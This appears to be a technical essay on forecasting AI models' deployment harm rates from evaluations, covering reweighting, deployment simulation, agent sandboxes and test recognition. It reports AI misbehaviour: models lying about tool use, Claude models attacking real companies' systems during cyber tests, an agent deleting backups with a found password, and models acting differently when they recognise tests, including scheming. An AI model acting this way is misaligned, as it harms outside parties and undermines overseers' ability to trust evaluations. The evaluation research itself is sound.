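| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

The harm rate was more than four times as high in Gujarati and Kannada as in English, even though the prompts were meant to have the same content. A developer who tested only in English would miss this difference.

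The evidence that linguistic distance explains the gap is much weaker. Shukla and colleagues did not compute a distance for any language, and the models refused slightly more often in Hindi and Marathi than in English. Gujarati, Hindi and Marathi belong to the Indo-Aryan branch of Indo-European, the same family as English, while Kannada is Dravidian. Yet Gujarati's results were almost the same as Kannada's, rather than similar to Hindi's as family relationships would predict. The amount of training data in each language could be a better explanation.

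To support the claim, Shukla and colleagues compare their results with refusal rates above 80% in French, Spanish and German. Those rates come from a different study, in which models also refused 82.7% of English prompts, more than twice the English rate that Shukla and colleagues measured. Much of the gap between European and Indian languages could therefore come from differences between the two studies' models and prompts.

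Responses that were neither refusals nor harmful also complicate the results. When asked in Kannada for help with a phishing email, for example, a model replied with facts about the Kannada language. A model that misunderstands a request may avoid harm by accident, so its harm rate could rise as its command of the language improves. Such responses were as common in English as in Gujarati, and less common in Hindi, yet Shukla and colleagues regard their large number in Indian languages as a sign that safety training breaks down across languages. Translation errors, or a judge that is less accurate in some languages, could also have affected the results.

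An embedding distance might not reveal the gap either. Developers often train multilingual embedding models to place translations close together, to support search across languages. With such a model, the English and Gujarati versions of the test could be almost the same distance from user traffic, even though the harm rate was 4.7% in English and 22% in Gujarati. A model that separates languages strongly would place both Gujarati and Hindi far from English, although the harm rate in Hindi was only 1.4 points higher than in English.

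## Replaying past user conversations on the new model

A laboratory can try to remove the difference between its test prompts and users' prompts instead of measuring it. It can reweight its test results to match users' mix of prompts, or run the new model on prompts that users have already sent.

### Reweighting the test

To reweight a test, the evaluator multiplies each result by P(x)/Q(x), the prompt's share among users divided by its share in the test. If the model's behaviour stays the same, the weighted average over Q equals the deployment rate:

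$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)=\sum_x P(x)\,h(x)$$

In the three-prompt example, the weights are 0.4/0.7 = 4/7, 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and 0.3/0.1 = 3. The weighted rate is 0.7 × 4/7 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 3 × 4% = 1.39%, which is the true deployment rate. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

The price is precision, because a few heavily weighted prompts can dominate the result. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

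$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 1,000 test prompts in the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,579, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,579, or about 633. This rule of thumb ignores where the harm is. In the original example, most of the harm is at position 3, which has the largest weight, and the 1,000 weighted tests give an estimate only as precise as one from about 360 prompts drawn directly from users. After the swap, most of the harm is at position 0, which has the smallest weight, and the same tests give an estimate as precise as one from about 1,460 user prompts.

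Real prompts rarely repeat, so the evaluator has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier, like the one behind the proxy A-distance, on equal numbers of users' prompts and test prompts. If it gives a prompt a probability c of coming from a user, the estimated weight is c/(1 − c). This works badly when the classifier is very accurate. GPT-5.2, for example, was nearly always right about which transcripts were tests. If the weights depend only on whether it flagged a transcript as a test, each unflagged test transcript gets a weight of 86 or more and each flagged one gets about 0.05. A thousand test transcripts then have an effective sample size of at most about 12.

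Reweighting cannot account for prompts that the test does not contain. In the earlier variant with 80% of test prompts at position 0 and the rest at position 1, the first two weights are 0.5 and 1.5, and calculating the third would require dividing by zero. The weighted rate is 0.19% because it leaves out the 30% of users' prompts that cause most of the harm. Rescaling the weights to average 1 raises the estimate to only 0.27%, a fifth of the true rate.

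### Oversampling rare harms

An evaluator who can choose which prompts to test can use weighting to measure rare harms more precisely. In the earlier example, 0.1% of deployment prompts are attacks, with a harm rate of 10%, and the rest have a harm rate of 0.001%. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would produce about one harmful response. The standard error would be about 0.0105 percentage points, nearly as large as the overall harm rate of 0.011%.

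Stratified sampling instead draws a fixed number from each group and weights the groups by their true shares. With 1,000 attacks and 9,000 ordinary prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.0035 points. A random sample would need about 92,000 prompts to reach the same error. However, the laboratory has to find 1,000 attacks and know how common attacks are. If attacks make up 0.2% of traffic and the laboratory assumes 0.1%, its estimate will be about half the true rate.

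Harm can also be rare among a model's answers to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Measuring an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 by plain sampling takes around a million samples, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026).

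Angell and colleagues therefore sampled from a copy of the model they had steered towards harmful answers. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This matched the results of plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The copy must be able to produce every answer the original can, for the same reason that a test must include every kind of prompt that users send.

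### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation avoids estimating weights by drawing its prompts from users in the first place. OpenAI announced the method in June 2026, and Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
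3. Run an automated audit of these responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for the grader, a language model that judges whether a response shows a given misbehaviour. The share of responses it flags is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

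The new model writes only one response per conversation, so all earlier replies come from the old model. The replay therefore doesn't show how the new model would have changed the direction of the conversation. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their experiments were preliminary.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed or harmful content, such as hate, and the other nine covered misaligned behaviour or signs that the model was treating the conversation as a test. One of the nine was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes,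 but made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's usual tests on challenging prompts, which cover nine of the content categories. Over three releases, 13 category rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). With smaller changes included, deployment simulation predicted 20 of 27 directions correctly and the challenging prompts predicted 16.

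Three of the five cases that separate 12 from seven concern extremism. No model failed any of the challenging prompts on extremism, so the test based on them predicted no change and counted as wrong each time. The replay got the direction right, but the changes it forecast were only about 0.6 per 100,000, or roughly one response in a sample of 200,000 conversations, so luck could easily have reversed any of them.

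Deployment simulation also predicts the rates of misbehaviour themselves. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and model release, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5×. The correlation is high partly because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates, with a median error of about 1.5× for both methods.

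The formal comparison also showed no overall gain over the previous model's rates (p = 0.66). Deployment simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, made up of eight of the 11 where the rate changed by at least 1.5× and only three of the other nine. A laboratory most wants to know about changes, but it can't tell in advance which categories will change. Selecting those categories afterwards also favours deployment simulation, because the previous model's rate is by definition wrong by at least 1.5× in each of them.

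The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from the previous model's rate. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, which it predicted would fall to 1.7 per 100,000. The rate instead rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

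The audit for new misbehaviour has had less testing. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release. It was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic over this period, and it was fairly common, so the audit's ability to find rarer problems is largely unknown.

### Errors from the prompts and from the replay

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model send different prompts, or because the replay does not reproduce the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations after release. Comparing that replay with GPT-5.4's real responses gives the error from the replay environment, and comparing the same replay with the one on GPT-5.2's conversations gives the error from the change in prompts.

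Differences between the replay environment and the live product caused most of the largest errors. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generates responses, which they say they have since fixed. Tools also cause errors, because a web search or a file may return something different the second time.

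This is direct evidence about what a distance between prompts can detect. When GPT-5.4 answers its own users' prompts again, the two sets of prompts come from the same distribution, so any distance between them should be at the noise floor. The calculator-hacking forecast was still far off, because the transfer gap came from the change in behaviour rather than the new mix of inputs. Measuring only the distance between GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's conversations would not have warned a laboratory of its worst forecasting error.

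If the environment biases the old and new models in the same way, comparing their replays should cancel the bias. OpenAI does this when it forecasts whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. One could also forecast the new model's rate by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's replayed rate to the old model's. For harassment by GPT-5.4, this gives 54 per 100,000, which is much closer to the observed 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But across the nine content categories with published figures, this method improves four forecasts and worsens four, so the bias evidently differs between the models.

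Williams and colleagues also repeated the forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT conversations. Both replays used the same environment, so the difference probably comes mostly from the prompts. The prompts closer to deployment gave better forecasts, which fits the pattern LENS found over time. But two sources of prompts are too few to show how quickly errors grow with distance, or whether a Wasserstein distance would rank a third source correctly.

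Forecast errors also varied greatly between categories. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed WildChat on five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and observed rates. Errors were about 37 times as large in six categories related to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools, as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and few involved the kind of work modern agents do. All the categories used the same prompts, so a single overall distance between WildChat and current traffic could not have shown which forecasts were unreliable.

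Distribution distance might help a laboratory choose which conversations to replay. Misbehaviour rates often varied more between weeks of a single model's deployment than between successive models, though OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during that time. Williams and colleagues think they should have sampled from the most recent weeks instead of a long period. A laboratory could measure the distance between each past week's prompts and the latest ones, and check whether weeks with smaller distances gave better forecasts.

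### Testing any predictor with advance forecasts

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes testing whether developers understand their own evaluations. In a prediction evaluation, a developer sees the results of one set of tests and predicts the results of another set without running it. A judge then scores the predictions. A developer that can't predict how its model will behave on new tests probably can't predict how it will behave with users either.

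In Chan's main example, a developer asks a regulator for permission to release a model. The regulator builds new tests of the same kind as the developer's, but with more varied inputs, and describes them in detail. The developer then predicts whether the model will succeed at each task, working in a monitored setting without access to the tests. If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, the regulator could require more testing, closer monitoring or a delay.

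Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts, such as the model's size. A regulator might also want to penalise understating a danger more heavily than overstating it, but developers could then protect themselves by always predicting the worst. Chan therefore suggests judging the reasoning behind the predictions as well.

The exercise may also not be worthwhile, because a laboratory could run the second set of tests and learn the results directly, and perhaps nobody will predict them well. Even successful predictions would be only indirect evidence about deployment, since the second set may differ from real use in the same ways as the first. Deployment simulation avoids this problem by checking its forecasts against real traffic. Williams and colleagues write that safety evaluations should be forecasts that are scored after release, as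 well as tests to pass beforehand.

The same procedure could test whether a distance measure improves forecasts. Before release, the laboratory would register a formula, fitted to earlier releases, that predicts the harm rate in deployment from a test suite's harm rate and the suite's distance from recent traffic. After release, it would check whether these forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rates, the unadjusted test results and a replay. If adding the distance to a replay doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, the laboratory has no reason to use the distance for forecasting.

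The history of the GPT-5.4 study shows why these details need to be public. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, before release, which did not significantly beat either the previous model's rates (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). In April, still without having seen the outcomes, they improved the replay and registered new forecasts, and the p-values fell to 0.20 and 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in the baseline figures. One was GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. After they corrected both mistakes, the final p-values were 0.66 and 0.047. Without the registrations, outsiders could not tell how much the result depended on these changes.

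The scoring rule also affects which method wins. Williams and colleagues registered a likelihood score, which penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed count. For a forecast p and an observed rate r, the penalty per response is

$$-\big(r\log p+(1-r)\log(1-p)\big)$$

Common misbehaviours influence this score most. The replay forecast extremism more accurately than the previous rate did, but this gain was only about 1/70 the size of its loss on fabricated facts. A laboratory that cares more about rare, severe harms would need to choose a different rule or weight the categories by severity, and it should do so before seeing any results.

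A forecasting record also takes time to build, especially if the method keeps changing. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the replay software since making them.

### What a replay cannot cover

Only the developer has a random sample of its users' recent conversations. Outsiders can use the public WildChat dataset instead, and forecasts based on it correctly identified which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5× to 3.1×, though this difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI's sample left out business customers, developers using its programming interface, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for them.

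The check after release uses the same grader as the forecast, so both can be wrong in the same way. If the grader misses half of all harmful responses, a forecast that matches the check exactly will still be half the true rate. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card that its grader for fabricated facts has relatively low precision, so many of the responses it flags may be false alarms. To detect some other categories, the grader has to read the model's reasoning, and it could miss them if future models' reasoning became less revealing or harder to follow.

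Replays are also likely to miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a remedy.

Stratified sampling cannot help with uses that don't yet exist. If a new model can manage a company's accounts and the old one could not, the old conversations will contain few or no such requests to oversample. The laboratory would have to write tests for the new use or release the model to a small group first.

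## Agents, tools and models that recognise tests

So far, "input" has meant a prompt or conversation that exists before the model responds. An agent's inputs also depend on its own behaviour, because it runs commands, opens files and sends network requests, and the result of each action becomes part of its next input. Measuring the distance between opening requests in evaluation and deployment therefore leaves out most of the input the agent will receive.

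### How an agent shapes its own inputs

Call a complete run a trajectory. It starts with an opening request x, followed by an action a₁, the environment's response o₁, a second action a₂, and so on for T steps. The probability of a trajectory τ in deployment is

$$P(\tau)=P(x)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid\text{run so far})\;e(o_t\mid\text{run so far},a_t)$$

Here π is the model's probability of taking each action and e is the environment's probability of giving each response. A test has its own distribution of requests, Q(x), and its own environment. A distance between prompt distributions compares only P(x) with Q(x), so it misses differences in e, which depends on files, permissions and network connections that the prompt may not mention.

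The trajectory distribution depends on the model's policy π, so two models that get the same requests in the same environment still have different trajectory distributions. A distance measured on the old model's runs may therefore not apply to the new model. Reweighting the old runs to match the new model doesn't help much, because each run's weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step. If the new model is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 recorded actions, that run gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and a few such runs would dominate the estimate.

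Small differences in the environment also add up over a long run. If a sandbox responds differently from the live system at 1% of steps, a 100-step run has a 63% chance of meeting at least one difference. Failures can increase even faster with task length. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cites a result by Ross and Bagnell for a robot trained to copy an expert. The robot makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert visited. One mistake can take it into situations that no demonstration covered, where it may fail at every remaining step. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of failed steps is then up to about εT(T + 1)/2. With ε at 0.1%, that is 0.055 for a 10-step task and about 5 for a 100-step task, so a task ten times as long can have about ninety times as many failures. This is the worst case, and an agent that notices its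 mistakes and recovers will do much better, but a test of short tasks could still badly understate the harm in long ones.

### The same request in a sandbox and on a live system

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing backup job, and the agent finds an administrator's password in a file. The agent repairs the job properly in 95% of runs, but in the other 5% it uses the password to delete old backups without asking, which the scoring rule counts as harmful. The password works on the live system, so the harm rate there is 5%.

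A laboratory could test this agent in two sandboxes. One has no network access, so the password fails, the agent deletes nothing and the measured harm rate is 0%. The other contains a convincing copy of the backup server, so the agent deletes the copied backups in 5% of runs. The table gives the total variation distance between each sandbox and the live system, assuming everything else is the same.

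| Distance between | Closed sandbox and live system | Copied server and live system | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening prompts | 0 | 0 | Test prompts and users' prompts |
| Trajectories | 0.05 | 0 | Complete runs of the new model in both settings |
| Environment states | 1 | 1 | Snapshots of files, permissions and network access in both settings |
| **Transfer gap** | **+5 points** | **0 points** | |

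The distance between prompts is zero for both sandboxes, although only one of them gives the right harm rate. The distance between environment states is at its maximum for both, because every live run starts with a password to a real server and no sandbox run does. A Wasserstein distance between states could be more informative, but someone would have to decide how much a working password matters compared with, say, a renamed file. Evaluators may also have no right to inspect users' systems.

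The distance between trajectories does match the gap. But to compute it, the laboratory needs runs of the new model on live systems, and with those it could count the deletions directly. In this example it would do better to score attempted deletions instead of successful ones, which would give 5% in the closed sandbox too.

Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company's chat application, found a real company with a nearly identical name, and attacked it. The prompts would have been the same in a properly closed sandbox, so no measure of distance between prompts could have detected the open connection.

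### Simulating the tools

A laboratory can rarely recreate every system an agent might interact with, and testing on live systems can cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes such a case from July 2026. AISI had given agents open internet access for a cybersecurity test, and some of them acted against real people and organisations without permission.

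Williams and colleagues tried a safer approach, in which a language model writes the responses that the tools would have given. They used about 120,000 coding trajectories from OpenAI's own employees, all with a full record of the code at the time. The simulator could draw on four aids:

- the original run, so that a repeated command could get its recorded response
- a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, in which it could run commands
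- a database of commands and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

The researchers tested the result with a discriminator built on GPT-5.4. It received the shared beginning of a conversation and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

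One can turn these figures into distances. If a discriminator picks correctly with probability A, the total variation distance between real and simulated runs, averaged over conversations, is at least

$$1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}$$

At first A was 88.4%, so the distance was at least 0.52. With all the aids, A was 50.5%, so the distance was at least 0.005. The true distance could still be large if the runs differ in ways that this discriminator does not detect.

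The test is also insensitive to rare differences. Suppose 1% of simulated runs contain a destructive command that never appears in real runs. A discriminator that always detects the command, and guesses when it is absent, is right 1% + 99% × 0.5 = 50.5% of the time. The researchers observed the same accuracy, but an error of one percentage point would be about five times the rate at which GPT-5.4 lied about tools in ChatGPT.

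The models used in the test are another reason for caution. GPT-5.4 produced the real continuations and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones. Before GPT-5.5's release, OpenAI found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The two models therefore probably misbehaved at different rates, yet the discriminator performed close to chance. GPT-5.4 also ran the simulator, so the simulator and the discriminator may share blind spots. However, Williams and colleagues tried to strengthen the discriminator by improving its instructions and the simulator's in turn over eight rounds.

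A comparison of misbehaviour rates is more direct evidence. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding traffic with simulated tools, OpenAI found that the model's misbehaviour rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. It is less clear how well this works for a new model, because the original run is less useful to the simulator when the new model takes a very different path. A new kind of misbehaviour may well start with such a path.

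### Simulation and reality in robotics

Roboticists have a similar problem, because they often train and test control programs, called policies, in a simulator before using a real robot. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes measures of the gap between simulator and world from measures of how well performance transfers. The sim-to-real correlation coefficient is the correlation between policies' simulated and real performance. Offline replay error is measured by repeating a real robot's recorded actions in the simulator and comparing the resulting paths, which is useful when running a new policy on a real robot isn't feasible. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) similarly distinguishes differences in success rates from divergence between trajectories.

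Some roboticists use the same distances as evaluators of language models, but to tune simulators. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) computes the Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy between simulated and real runs of Spot, a four-legged robot, given the same commands. The researchers adjusted the simulator's parameters to reduce these distances. This is a sensible way to improve a simulator, but it doesn't establish how often a robot will fall at a given distance.

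*REALM* (2025), a benchmark for robot arms, reports a distance alongside measured performance. Progress on tasks in the simulator correlated highly with progress on a real robot. The parts of the image that a robot-control model attended to were also similar in simulated and real images, scoring 0.85 out of 1. This suggests that the simulated images did not greatly distort the model's decisions. But a single similarity score for one simulator isn't enough to establish whether results from less realistic simulators would transfer worse.

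*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) shows why a distance might fail as a predictor. The paper ranked five policies in simulation and on a real robot. The two rankings agreed perfectly when the policies were scored on performance (correlation 1.0), but not when the scoring emphasised stability (−0.3). With only five policies, −0.3 could easily be chance, but it is far from perfect agreement. Both scores used the same simulator and policies, so a single distance between simulated and real motion could not have predicted which ranking would carry over. A worst-case estimate of each policy's simulated score worked better for stability, raising the correlation to 0.9 in simulations with disturbances and to 0.3 in those without.

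*Physical AI* recommends identifying the type of gap between simulation and reality before trying to fix it. Besides differences in physics and in the mix of tasks, it describes an objective gap, in which success in the simulator is not real success. A simulator might count a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. Distances between inputs or motions would not detect this scoring error. Safety tests that rely on automated judges can have the same problem.

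### Test recognition as a distance

If a model can tell tests from real use, its accuracy measures the distance between the two. As noted earlier, GPT-5.2 flagged at least 98.9% of test runs as tests but only 5.38% of real conversations, which gives a proxy A-distance of at least 1.87 out of 2. The total variation distance is at least the difference between those two rates, about 0.935, so the total variation bound is too loose to be useful for any realistic harm rate.

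Much of this distance comes from format. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious cues to identify tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from users trying out the model or wanting help with school assignments.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested how much format affects open-weight models' ability to tell tests from real use. On ordinary transcripts, the best of 37 models had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. They then used 5,733 prompts that combined test-like and casual formats with both test and deployment contexts, so that format no longer indicated the context. The best AUC fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, hardly better than guessing.

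The measured distance also depends on which model judges the transcripts and which questions it is asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Needham and colleagues (2025) tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. Li and colleagues updated the transcripts and tested 12 models, whose AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. By the formula used for the tool simulator, the lowest and highest of these AUCs imply total variation distances of at least 0.31 and 0.53. They also found that using one fixed set of questions for every model, instead of the best questions for each, lowered the AUC by up to 0.08.

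These judges' scores depend partly on which model wrote the replies, not just on whether the conversation is a test. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding conversations that those same models had produced. Every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model had written the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Replacing up to nine of the final messages with the judge's own did not remove the effect. A laboratory could therefore get a different distance by switching from one company's logs to another's, even if both contained only real use.

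### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would with users. To measure changes in behaviour directly, Nayan and colleagues define the safety validity gap. They take a safety measure S, such as the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, and compare it in two contexts with the same underlying task:

$$\text{SVG}=|S_{c_1}-S_{c_2}|$$

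Researchers gave 35 open models 200 harmful prompts, either unchanged or with one of four added framings. Average compliance was 18.0% for the unchanged prompts and 18.1% with an academic framing. It fell to 12.2% when the prompt stated that the situation was real, and to 13.2% when it stated that a grader would assess the response. Compliance dropped by as much as 44.3 points in individual models. To check the procedure, the researchers ran identical harmless prompts twice, and the results differed by 0.14 points on average.

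Small additions to a prompt can change behaviour considerably or hardly at all. Embedding distance would probably be small for all of these framings, so it could not have predicted which ones would matter. The results are weaker evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour, because telling models that the situation was real had almost the same effect as telling them that a grader was watching, with an average gap of one point. Both framings may simply have made the models more cautious.

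The size of the gap also depends on the safety measure and on the judge. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused 16.5% of requests framed as real and 10.7% of those framed as hypothetical. Compliance hardly changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. In the experiment with 35 models, 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing showed significant effects when a language model judged the responses, but only one did when a simple keyword search was used.

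A line or two in a long agent transcript can make an even bigger difference. Anthropic reran Claude Opus 4.7 from points more than 1,800 actions into its attack on the real company. With the transcript unchanged, the model accessed or attacked the company's system in about 69% of reruns. Adding a domain registration record indicating that the company was real and years old left the rate at about 67%. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a more forceful note in the user's message cut it to zero. Judging by the percentages, each version probably had about 48 reruns, so the difference between 69% and 67% may be a single run. The model had already acknowledged that the company was real, but it seems to have assumed that it had permission to attack.

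Among the open models, those that were best at telling tests from real use were the least affected by the framings, with a correlation of −0.79. Controlling for model size weakened this relationship only slightly. A distance based on how well a model recognises tests would therefore have ranked these models' sensitivity to framing in roughly the wrong order.

A developer can't assume that a model treats a test as real use just because it doesn't mention being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on the internal activations of six open models. The probes separated test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the probe's score for a prompt was barely correlated with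 such signs. The probes may partly detect format, since the test prompts came from benchmarks and the real users' prompts came from WildChat.

Even if recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, the change could make the model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises work by Schoen and colleagues on tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. In those tests, reasoning about being tested could reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them, so the models looked safer than they might be in real use. Nayan and colleagues found the opposite effect when they altered the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for tests made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and shifting them towards the pattern for real use made it less likely.

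In Anthropic's simulated versions of its incidents, belief in a test was also associated with more harm. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model described the situation in its reasoning as fake in some way. If these models behave better when they believe the consequences are real, the test overstates the harm they would do in real use. But the models were right that the environment was simulated, and the automated tester was actively trying to provoke misbehaviour.

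Mythos 5's stated belief that the internet was a simulation may also have been an excuse. In the real incident, it kept to this description despite considerable evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this clearer, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.
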